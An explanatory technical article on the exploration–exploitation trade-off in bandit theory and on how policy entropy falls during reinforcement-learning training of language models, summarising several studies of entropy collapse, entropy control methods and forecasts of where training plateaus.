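1. The learner starts with a probability distribution over the possible mean rewards of each option.
2. It draws one value at random from each option's distribution.
3. It plays the option with the highest draw.
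4. It updates that option's distribution using the result, and repeats from step 2.

Suppose the gambler's left machine has paid three times in five plays and her right machine once in five. If she began by treating every payout rate as equally likely, the right machine's draw will be higher about 12% of the time, so she plays it with that probability. After 50 plays of each machine with the same success rates, the probability is below one in 10,000. An option therefore keeps getting trials while it might still be the best, but rarely gets one once it almost certainly isn't.

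The entropy of her choices drops from 0.37 to almost zero over those plays, although she is exploring sensibly. A fall in entropy alone therefore does not show that a learner explores too little.

### Discounting and the Gittins index

Many learners value early rewards more than late ones. With a discount factor α of 0.9 per round, a reward ten rounds away is worth about a third of an immediate one.

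John Gittins found an exact solution for this case. The Gittins index of an option is the highest charge per round at which the option would still be worth playing, if the learner could stop at any time. The best strategy is to play whichever option has the highest index in each round. This holds when the options are independent, unplayed options don't change, and the discount factor is constant.

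Suppose an untested machine has a 10% chance of paying 1 in every round and a 90% chance of never paying anything. One play is enough to find out which. Its index is

0.1 / (1 − α + 0.1α)

The untested machine's index is 0.53 when α is 0.9 and 0.92 when α is 0.99. If another machine reliably pays 0.6, the more patient learner should try the untested machine, but the less patient one never should. A patient learner also persists longer with options that have had bad results, because it gives more weight to the many later rounds in which a discovery would be useful.

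The less patient learner has a 10% chance of missing a machine that would have paid 1 forever. It never finds this out, because a machine's index changes only when the learner plays it. An ideal learner that discounts future rewards can therefore settle permanently on an inferior option, and even a patient one can do so after a run of bad luck. The Lai–Robbins result doesn't apply, because discounting gives losses in the distant future almost no weight.

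### When only the final choice counts

Regret depends on every reward during learning, but sometimes only the final decision matters. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a researcher who tests versions of a drug on mice to choose one for human trials, and isn't concerned with what happens to the mice. Exploration then has no downside except that it uses up the experiment's budget, so it doesn't need to decline as results come in.

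With two options, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, a researcher who splits the trials equally has less than a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of recommending the wrong option. A strategy that minimises regret tries the inferior option only about 74 times, so its chance of error is very roughly one in 10,000. Strategies that are ideal for collecting rewards are therefore poor for making the final choice as reliable as possible.

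Training a language model partly resembles the drug experiment. Users receive only the finished model, so a wrong answer during training does little harm beyond using computing time. By this standard, a decline in exploration that is ideal for a gambler could be too fast for a training run.

### A changing world

All these results assume that the options stay the same. If they can change, a learner that has almost stopped exploring may not notice that another option has become the best. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, with two options and a sufficiently long run of n steps, a strategy with regret R in a fixed world has regret of at least n/(22R) in some world with at most two changes. Reducing regret in the fixed world therefore raises the minimum regret in that changing world.

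A learner with a regret of 152 over a billion rounds in a fixed world, where the gap is 0.5, tries the inferior option about 304 times. If the run is divided into 152 equal blocks of about 6.6 million rounds, at least one block has an expected number of these trials no greater than two. If the inferior option's mean rises by 1 during that block, it becomes better than the favourite by 0.5. Two noisy results will often fail to reveal the change, and by the theorem the expected loss is at least about 300,000. The learner could guard against this only by exploring more, which would raise its regret in the fixed world.

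If changes keep coming, the learner has to keep exploring at a positive rate. One method in *Bandit Algorithms* keeps the probability of choosing each option at or above a minimum. For k options and a run of n rounds that changes divide into m stretches, a good minimum is about √(m/(nk)). With two options, each should keep a probability of at least 0.7% if a change comes every 10,000 rounds, and at least 2.2% if one comes every 1,000 rounds. If the rate of change stays the same, so does the minimum, however long the run lasts.

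UCB rules can adapt to change by forgetting old results. A sliding-window version uses only results from a fixed number of recent rounds, so an option the learner hasn't played in that window counts as untested and gets another trial. Another version gradually reduces the weight of old results. Both need a setting for how quickly to forget, and the best setting depends on how often the options change.

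Exploring and then committing permanently to one option is therefore reasonable when the world is fixed and the horizon is known, but a bad strategy when the world keeps changing. Once a change makes another option the best, the learner loses reward in every round and collects no evidence of its mistake. Some changes are predictable, though. Gym advertisements do better in January than in July, and a learner that ignores the date would have to keep rediscovering this. If it uses the date, it can learn the seasonal pattern once and let its exploration decline.

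## Exploration measured as entropy during training

Common training software logs a model's policy entropy during training, so entropy is often the most detailed record of declining exploration in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In many runs, entropy falls quickly at first and then more slowly. But the speed varies widely between runs, depending on the algorithm, the model, the task and even how the software rounds numbers.

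### How a training run records entropy

At each training step, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch. The software typically averages entropy over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers and problems, and logs one number. Each point on the curve therefore measures the current model's average uncertainty as it writes its own answers to that batch.

Projects average entropy over a batch in different ways, so two projects could log different figures for the same model. Suppose a batch contains a 900-token answer with an average entropy of 0.2 nats (the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms) and a 100-token answer with an average of 0.6 nats. Averaging within each answer first, then across the two answers, gives 0.40. The code that Verma recommends averages over every token in the batch at once, which gives 0.24.

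Calculating entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which may have over 100,000 entries. A method that takes less computation records −ln p for only the token that the model drew. The average of these values over many draws approaches the entropy, but single readings are noisy. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each reading is either 0.22 or 1.61, although the entropy is 0.50.

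### Eleven models without entropy control

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast entropy falls when training includes no bonus for high entropy and no penalty for departing from the base model. The researchers trained 11 open base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. They tried GRPO and three other algorithms. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 512 problems, and the researchers discarded problems whose answers were all right or all wrong.

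Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps (single updates to the weights). By step 800 the figures were 94% and over 93%. Because entropy ended near zero, the entropy percentages are also roughly shares of the starting entropy.

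Entropy and accuracy moved together so closely that Cui and colleagues fitted a formula linking them. They don't consider the pattern universal, because other researchers have seen different entropy curves with other models or when a model was trained on answers it had not generated.

### Why rewarding likely answers lowers entropy

A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for each possible token. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total, so a higher logit means a higher probability. If an update changes the logit of each token a by a small amount δₐ, entropy changes by approximately

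ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, δ)

Cov is the covariance, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. When tokens that were already likely tend to get larger increases, Cov is positive and entropy falls.

The result takes three steps to derive:

1. The update changes each probability by about pₐ(δₐ − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average logit change, weighted by probability.
2. Since the probabilities must still add up to one, the change in entropy is about −Σ ln pₐ × (change in pₐ).
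3. Putting the first expression into the second gives −Σ pₐ(δₐ − δ̄) ln pₐ, which is the negative of the covariance.

With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, the covariance is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)) multiplied by the change in the gap between their logits. At 0.80 and 0.20 that is about 0.22 times the change in the gap. The approximation is close even for fairly large moves:

| New probabilities | Change in logit gap | Predicted change in entropy | Actual entropy |
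|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 / 0.15 | +0.35 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | −0.29 | +0.06 | 0.56 |

The rewards determine whether the gap between the two logits widens or narrows. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the expected change in an action's logit is the product of the action's probability, its advantage and the learning rate, which sets the size of updates. If the likely action is correct and the unlikely one is wrong, their advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The gap widens by 0.32 times the learning rate, and entropy falls. If the unlikely action is the correct one, the gap narrows by the same amount, and entropy rises.

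Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that when an update raises one token's logit and leaves the others alone, entropy falls if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and rises if it is below. In the two-action example this threshold is 0.61. The threshold is lower when the model is more uncertain. At an entropy of 2 it is 0.14, so rewarding a token with a probability of 0.3 lowers entropy. At an entropy of 0.5, rewarding the same token raises it. Penalties have the opposite effect, so a model also loses entropy when training removes its rare mistakes.

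A GRPO update also lowers the other tokens' logits, which shifts the threshold. In the two-action example, rewarding the unlikely action once raises entropy four times as much as rewarding the likely action once lowers it. But the model chooses the likely action four times as often, so if both earned the same advantage, the effects would cancel on average. Wang and colleagues proved that this balance holds generally when a model trains on its own fresh samples. Under this approximation, random rewards would leave entropy unchanged on average. Entropy falls steadily only if likely tokens earn better rewards than unlikely ones, as they do when a base model already tends to favour correct answers.

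Cui and colleagues checked the covariance result in a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, large early in training and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easier problems, where the model's likely answers are more often right. The match is encouraging because the derivation treats each logit as separately adjustable, whereas changing one weight in a real network alters many logits at once.

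A tiny share of tokens has a large effect on entropy. At the first training step, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens, but 5.65 over the 0.02% of tokens where it was highest. Those tokens contributed about 0.001 of the 0.003. When the researchers penalised large changes to the highest-covariance tokens, at most 0.2% of the total, entropy stayed at more than ten times the level where it flattened out under ordinary GRPO. Engineers can therefore change the speed of the decline with a small adjustment to the algorithm.

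### Turning curves into half-lives

If entropy falls exponentially from H₀ to H₁ in t steps, its half-life is

t ln 2 / ln(H₀/H₁)

The average model in the study by Cui and colleagues had about 27% of its entropy left after 200 steps, which gives a half-life of 106 steps.

Verma reports two much smaller projects. One trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Without entropy control, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, a half-life of 175 steps. The other trained a model with 14 billion parameters to fix software bugs, rewarding it only when the corrected program passed its tests. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and by then its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens.

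| Run | Change in entropy | Steps | Half-life if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, average of 11 models, steps 0–200 | 100% to 27% of start | 200 | 106 |
| The same models, steps 200–800 | 27% to 6% of start | 600 | 276 |
| Verma, search agent | 0.188 to 0.070 | 250 | 175 |
| Verma, coding agent | 0.42 to 0.03 | about 30 | about 8 |

The first two rows show that the average decline was not exponential. With a constant half-life of 106 steps, only 0.5% of the entropy would have remained at step 800, but about 6% did.

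The covariance result predicts a slowdown of this kind. Suppose the likelier of two actions is always the correct one. When its probability is 0.80, an average update removes a fraction of the remaining entropy equal to 0.14 times the learning rate. That multiplier falls to 0.067 at a probability of 0.95 and to 0.016 at 0.99. A nearly certain model rarely tries the wrong action, so it has little to learn from. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the slowdown in this example but doesn't remove it.

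Averaging over models could also produce the slowdown. If seven of the 11 models had a constant half-life of 50 steps and the other four a constant half-life of 300, the average would be 27% after 200 steps and 6% after 800, matching the observed figures. It's therefore impossible to tell from the averages whether entropy fell exponentially in any single model.

Between steps 200 and 800, the average also falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. An exact 1/t decline would have left 7% at step 800. For a gambler facing slot machines that never change, exploring at a rate proportional to 1/t is a good long-run strategy. But the similarity doesn't show that the models explored well, because it rests on two points and because entropy is not the share of choices that a learner spends exploring.

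For the search agent the evidence is thinner still. Verma logged the entropy only at the start and the end of the run, and drew the curve between them by interpolation. Many shapes pass through the same two points:

| Shape of the decline | Step 50 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.154 | 0.115 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Straight line | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.070 | 0, reached at step 398 |
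| Proportional to 1/(1 + ct) | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.070 | 0.024 |
| Fast drop, then level | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The constant c is 0.0067 here. A half-life of 175 steps fairly summarizes how much entropy the agent lost in those 250 steps, but it can't be used to predict what would have happened next. Testing whether the decline is exponential takes at least a third reading, and in practice many readings from repeated runs, because each reading also depends on which problems happened to be in the batch.

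### Steps, answers and computation

Half-lives in steps are also hard to compare because runs use very different numbers of answers per update. In a later experiment, Cui and colleagues made eight updates from each round of 2,048 answers, or one for every 256. At that rate, 106 steps use about 27,000 answers. The same number of steps would use about 54,000 at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 answers per update, and about 217,000 in a run that made one update from each round of 2,048.

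In the covariance formula, doubling the learning rate doubles the expected change in entropy per update, so it roughly halves entropy's half-life in training steps, even if the model, problems, rewards and algorithm stay the same.

The measured rate of decline also depends on whether it is calculated per step or per unit of computation. Generating a token takes roughly 64 times as much computation in a model with 32 billion parameters as in one with 0.5 billion, and the 11 models in the average span that range. The computation per step can also change within a run. Suppose that every 100 steps, entropy halves and the answers double in length. The half-life in steps is constant, but each halving takes about twice as much computation as the one before.

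Each answer is one attempt that earns a reward, so the number of answers is the closest equivalent to the gambler's number of plays and the most natural unit for comparing a training run with the theory of ideal exploration. The amount of computation is more useful for predicting how much exploration a given budget allows.

### Algorithms that lower or preserve entropy

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms under similar conditions in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on competition maths and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. They ran each combination three times.

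The algorithms differ mainly in how often they reuse a batch of answers and how they limit each update:

- **RLOO** compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group. It makes one update and then collects new answers.
- **GRPO and LOOP** make several updates from the same batch. They stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved more than 20% up or down from its value when the model wrote the answers.
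- **DAPO** raises the upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%.
- **GSPO** sets its limits on the probability of the whole answer, again with slightly more room for increases.

Reusing a batch tends to make entropy fall faster because the model changes more before it collects new data. The limits slow this decline. If they held exactly for every token, entropy at any one position could fall by at most 20% per batch, so halving it would take more than three batches.

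Raising only the upper limit lets the probability of a rare but useful token grow faster. A token that starts at 1% and rises by the maximum in ten successive batches reaches 6.2% with a 20% limit and 11.8% with a 28% limit.

Petrenko and colleagues also tested two methods that steer entropy towards its starting level. ADAPO raises DAPO's upper limit when entropy is below that level and lowers it when entropy is above. REPO-R adds to GRPO a larger reward for rare successful tokens, and doubles or halves the extra amount as entropy drifts. The table gives the change in entropy between the original model and the checkpoint with the best score:

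| Algorithm | AppWorld, 8B | AppWorld, 32B | Maths, 8B | Maths, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −64% | −57% | −47% | +40% |
| LOOP | −53% | −60% | not reported | not reported |
| RLOO | +4% | −36% | −29% | +28% |
| GSPO | +2% | −14% | +37% | not reported |
| DAPO | +40% | +298% | +158% | +519% |
| ADAPO | −2% | +102% | +93% | +198% |
| REPO-R | −9% | +7% | +91% | +117% |

GRPO and LOOP usually lowered entropy the most, and over complete runs GRPO reduced it by nearly 90%. DAPO raised entropy in all four settings. But the algorithm alone doesn't determine the result, since GRPO's entropy was higher than at the start in the larger model's maths run. The maths columns cover only a short stretch of each run because the best maths scores came very early in training.

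Changing the base model can reverse the order. With the older Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly, while GRPO's and LOOP's did not. That model completed almost 40% of one set of test tasks before training, compared with under 10% for the Qwen3 models. A model that already favours successful actions earns most of its rewards for likely tokens, so the covariance result could explain RLOO's loss of entropy, but it doesn't explain why GRPO and LOOP avoided the same loss.

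High entropy doesn't guarantee good results either. On AppWorld, the algorithms that kept more entropy over the whole run generally scored better. But in maths with the larger model, DAPO's entropy rose to about six times its starting value, and DAPO still scored lowest on the 2024 AIME, with 43% against RLOO's 53%.

### The effect of rounding

Some of the difference between algorithms came from how the computer stored numbers. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but has three more bits of precision and a narrower range.

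A widely used training library rounded token log-probabilities to BF16 before comparing the new and old values. A token with a probability of 1% has a log-probability of −4.6, and near that value BF16 can store only multiples of 1/32. A true increase of 26% can therefore look like 28.4%, and DAPO's 28% limit then blocks an update it should have allowed.

Petrenko and colleagues proved that these rounding errors inflate the ratio of new to old probability on average. The upper limit therefore blocks more increases than it should, and the lower limit blocks fewer decreases, which works against DAPO's design. The rounding changed whether a token's update was blocked in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Yet when the researchers removed the rounding and also switched training to FP16, DAPO's entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing in the smaller model's AppWorld runs. The rounding had no measurable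 effect on RLOO, which makes only one update per batch.

They suggest that some earlier reports of entropy collapse may reflect numerical precision rather than a basic property of the algorithms. The models in those runs did lose entropy, because rounding changed what they learned. But a half-life measured in such a run would depend partly on the software library, even with the same algorithm, model and data.

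### Learning a second task

If falling entropy means a lasting loss of exploration, a model whose entropy has fallen should have more difficulty learning a new task. Petrenko and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on maths or AppWorld, then trained the best checkpoint on the other task. Whichever task came first, the models trained with GRPO did clearly worse on the second than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R. The reported curves are averages of three runs.

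The checkpoints came from different algorithms, so they may have differed in more than entropy. On AppWorld, DAPO also beat GRPO when training started from the original model, by 51% to 46% on the standard test tasks, so GRPO's poor result there may have little to do with the earlier maths training. The opposite order is better evidence, because GRPO did about as well as DAPO when the original model trained on maths, but fell behind when the model had trained on AppWorld first. The first stage of GRPO training seems to have made the model worse at learning maths, and lost entropy is a plausible cause. A more direct test would raise the entropy of the GRPO checkpoint, for instance with a higher sampling temperature, and see whether it learned the second task as well as the other checkpoints did.

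## Whether the entropy curve predicts where training will stall

In the 11 models that Cui and colleagues trained without entropy control, accuracy levelled off as entropy approached zero. They used this pattern to forecast the highest accuracy a run will reach from early readings of entropy and accuracy. The forecast was accurate in their own uncontrolled runs. It fails for many runs in which researchers changed the training method, because entropy can stay high while accuracy rises, and two runs with the same entropy can differ in accuracy.

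### The exponential law

The formula is

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is the score on test problems, H is the policy's entropy, and exp(H) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power H. The constants a and b are positive and fitted to each combination of model and training data. As entropy falls, exp(H) falls and the score rises. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a.

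The score forms a straight line when plotted against exp(H), with slope −a and intercept b, so the constants can be fitted by finding the line closest to the readings. Two checkpoints are enough in principle, since a = (R₂ − R₁)/(exp(H₁) − exp(H₂)). Cui and colleagues tested their models after every four rounds of training, and the two constants fitted more than 200 readings closely.

Take an invented run in which a is 0.3, b is 0.9 and entropy starts at 0.6:

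| Entropy | Share of entropy lost | Score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| 0.400 | 33% | 0.45 | 40% |
| 0.162 | 73% | 0.55 | 79% |
| 0.036 | 94% | 0.59 | 96% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 100% |

In the real models, the gains at the 73% and 94% marks were 76% and over 93%, so the example is close. The shares in the last column depend only on the starting entropy, not on a or b. Starting at 0.3 would give 76% instead of 79%.

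At entropies this low, the exponential law is nearly linear, so it predicts that the score rises roughly in proportion to the entropy lost. A straight line from the first row of the table to the last would stay within two percentage points of the law throughout.

The formula also contains no measure of time, so forecasting the score at step 1,000 requires knowing the entropy at step 1,000. The ceiling is a forecast only if entropy ends near zero.

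### Predicting late results from early ones

Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of their Qwen2.5 runs and used them to predict the scores over the next 200 steps. The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. For the final step alone, it was 0.5 in maths and 1.9 in programming.

Those 36 steps were 15% of the run, but they probably contained most of the improvement, because these models improved mostly at the start of training. In the invented example, a run that had made 80% of its gain would have about five points left to predict. A forecast that was off by one point would still be useful at that stage, but forecasting the ceiling from the start of training would be much harder. If the forecast used only the first two rows of the table, a one-point error in the second score would move the predicted ceiling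 from 60% to 62.5%.

They also extended the law to models of different sizes. In five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, a and b each changed by a roughly constant amount whenever the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor. For example, if the ceiling were 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 40% for one with 4 billion, it would be 50% for one with 16 billion. Cui and colleagues suggest that engineers could use small models to forecast the results of large ones without training the large ones. But the pattern comes from five models in one family, and it cannot continue indefinitely. In this example, the ceiling would pass 100% at about 16 trillion parameters.

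The constants a and b were the same when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with RLOO, and with PRIME, an algorithm that also uses a learned model to score partial answers. They concluded that the constants reflect the model and its training data, not the algorithm. If that were true of algorithms in general, nobody could raise the ceiling by training the same model on the same problems with a different algorithm.

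### Raising entropy and the score together

The paper's later experiments count against that conclusion. They tested two ways of limiting the influence of high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov leaves some of those tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov is the penalty that kept entropy far above its level under ordinary GRPO. According to the law, entropy that high should have meant a lower score. But replacing ordinary GRPO with KL-Cov raised the average over seven maths tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

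Other ways of keeping entropy up gave no such benefit. A well-chosen bonus for high entropy stabilised entropy but did not improve on the other methods, and a penalty for departing from the base model stabilised it but lowered accuracy. Cui and colleagues report seeing no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the point more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tried to keep its entropy near a threshold of 0.37, its value before training. When entropy fell below the threshold, the software applied a bonus for high entropy and strengthened it slightly at each step. When entropy rose above the threshold, the software switched the bonus off and gradually lowered the strength at which it would resume.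 Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and passed that of the run without entropy control, which had levelled off early.

Four of their 19 trained models show how loosely entropy and the score are connected. The scores are averages over 64 attempts at each problem:

| Training method | Entropy | Five maths tests | Programming and instruction-following |
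|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without entropy control | 0.018 | 45.0% | 21.1% |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.31 | 45.4% | 18.0% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.88 | 42.7% | 18.7% |

The last two models have the lowest and highest entropies of all 19, and their maths scores differ by 0.4 points. If a were 0.3, as in the invented example, their scores would differ by 42 points under the exponential law. All 19 models scored between 42% and 46% in maths, up from 20% before training.

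Keeping entropy high didn't improve results much on average either. The model with controlled entropy beat the uncontrolled one on both years of the AIME, by 34.0% to 31.4% and by 18.6% to 14.9%, but lost by seven points on another competition, the AMC. It also did worse outside maths. The experiment shows that a model can improve without using up its entropy, but gives little reason to think that preserving entropy is enough to improve it.

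### Correlations on different tests

Jin and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations between entropy and performance. This statistic compares rankings. It is +1 if the score always rises with entropy and −1 if it always falls. They used both the average score and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct:

| Test | Average score | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
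| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| MATH500 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva (maths and science) | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

Under the exponential law, the correlation between entropy and the average score should be close to −1 on every test. Only the programming test comes near that, although the models were trained only on maths. On the five maths tests, the correlations are mostly weak and differ in sign. Pass@64 correlates positively with entropy on all five, which fits the idea that varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

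### Three settings that change the speed

The same experiments show how easily an engineer can change the speed of the decline without changing the final score very much. Jin and colleagues identify three influences on it:

- **Clipping thresholds.** These limit how far an update can move a token's probability. With both limits at 20%, the trained model's entropy was 0.018. Raising the upper limit to 28% left it at 0.54. Raising the lower limit to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens lose probability faster, gave 0.016, and tightening it to 12% gave 0.047.
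- **Repeated updates on the same answers.** With one, two and four updates per batch, entropy ended at 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018. When the upper limit was 28%, entropy rose during training, and extra updates made it rise faster. Repetition therefore amplifies whichever change is already under way.
- **Diversity of the training problems.** Models usually ended with lower entropy when they trained on a cluster of similar problems than when they trained on the same number of randomly chosen ones. Smaller sets also lowered entropy.

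Going from one update per batch to four reduced the final entropy by 85% but raised the average maths score only from 44.1% to 45.0%. A model trained on about 600 similar problems did about as well as one trained on all 17,000. A steep entropy curve may therefore reflect these settings more than how much the model still has to learn.

### Entropy in right and wrong answers

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model trained for one pass through the same 8,000 problems. The final ranking of the methods varied with model size and the choice of test, and it didn't match their ranking by entropy.

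In the smaller model, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the best average over five maths tests, 27.8%, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored 23.4%. In the larger model, KL-Cov had the best average, 35.7%. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. Yet on MATH500 its final smaller model scored 61%, only a few points below the best, and its final larger model scored 71%, about six points below the best.

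One run stalled for a different reason. The larger model's MATH500 score under Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format dropped from 95% to 1%. Because nearly every attempt failed, the model had hardly any differences in reward to learn from.

The explanation that Yu and colleagues offer is that average entropy mixes several kinds of uncertainty. It can be split exactly into two parts:

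H = p·H₊ + (1 − p)·H₋

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed, H₊ is the average entropy in successful attempts and H₋ the average in failed ones. Failed attempts had higher entropy in all 12 models compared, even when the comparison included only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. For 10 of the 12, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

Entropy can therefore fall simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose failed attempts have an average entropy of 0.5 and successful ones 0.2. If the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, overall entropy falls from 0.44 to 0.26, even though neither group's average has changed. This could explain part of the close link between entropy and accuracy in uncontrolled runs. It can't explain a fall to nearly zero, which requires successful attempts to lose entropy too.

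These rankings are tentative because Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model and weighted all five tests equally in the average, including AIME papers on which a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The GTPO result is harder to attribute to chance, since a model with entropy close to zero still scored 35 points higher than its base model on MATH500. In their measurements, the covariance explanation of entropy correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. Researchers can therefore predict the change in entropy much better than its effect on the score.

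### Keeping entropy on a chosen curve

If falling entropy causes the plateau, a run with controlled entropy should keep improving after an ordinary run has stopped. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, tried this with a feedback controller similar to a thermostat. At each step it calculates

α = Kₚ(H − H\*) + Kᵢ × (sum of earlier gaps)

where H\* is the target entropy and each gap is the entropy at that step minus the target. The constants Kₚ and Kᵢ set the strength of the response to the present gap and to the accumulated ones. The software then multiplies the effect of very likely tokens by 1 + α in correct answers and by 1 − α in wrong ones.

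Their main experiments used a target of 0.1, a Kₚ of 1 and a Kᵢ of 0.01. If entropy has dropped to 0.05 and the earlier gaps add up to −5, α is −0.10. Likely tokens then count 10% less in correct answers and 10% more in wrong ones, which pushes entropy back up. The running total is needed when the software makes several updates from each batch, because responding only to the current gap leaves entropy permanently off target.

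Ordinary GRPO lost much of its entropy after about 1,000 steps of training on fresh answers, and its performance then declined. The controlled run kept improving and finished with an average of 58.7% on six maths tests, against 55.2% for GRPO. With several updates per batch, the gap was larger, with 54.7% for the controlled run and 49.3% for GRPO. When Yang and colleagues switched the controller on late in a GRPO run, shortly before its entropy would have fallen, the scores rose again. They warn that users must choose the target by hand, and that the method may help little where entropy is already stable.

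*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Entrocraft, a method that controls entropy by discarding some of the model's answers. When entropy is below the intended range, Entrocraft trains only on answers that scored at or below their group's average, and when entropy is above the range, it trains only on answers at or above that average. Designers can therefore make a run's entropy follow almost any curve they choose.

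They compared three curves over 400,000 training samples with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters. A constant target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then the model made few mistakes, so each correction depended on a small number of wrong answers. A steady decline from about 0.65 to 0.15 worked best, slightly ahead of one that followed a cosine curve. The steady decline also delayed the plateau:

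| Training samples | GRPO, MATH500 | Entrocraft, MATH500 | GRPO, AIME 2025 | Entrocraft, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 76.9% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| 200,000 | 75.4% | 78.9% | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| 300,000 | 75.6% | 79.3% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| 400,000 | 76.6% | 79.9% | 9.4% | 16.2% |

The model trained with GRPO improved little after the first 100,000 samples, while the one trained with Entrocraft was still improving at 400,000. The Entrocraft model's lead roughly doubled on both tests between those two points. Long runs may therefore benefit more from entropy control than short ones, which could help explain why Jin and colleagues found such small differences on average.

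Even the best curve declined, so the experiment doesn't show that exploration should stay constant. It also can't prove that entropy made the difference, because discarding correct answers changes which problems and mistakes the model learns from, and that might help for reasons other than entropy. Li and colleagues themselves argue that entropy changes are not directly tied to performance.

Researchers also haven't agreed on the best shape for the entropy curve. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) proposes one curve that rises and then falls, and another that falls, rises when entropy nears a fifth of its starting value, and then falls again.

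### Forecasting from computation

A forecast of the plateau doesn't have to involve entropy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, predict the score from the amount of computation, measured in hours of work by one graphics processor (GPU-hours). They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

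R₀ is the score at the start, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Khatri and colleagues recommend a recipe called ScaleRL. When they used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.61, a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. On this curve, the model makes 50% of its gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000. They also fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of such runs, and these closely matched the results over the next 8,000. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 100,000.

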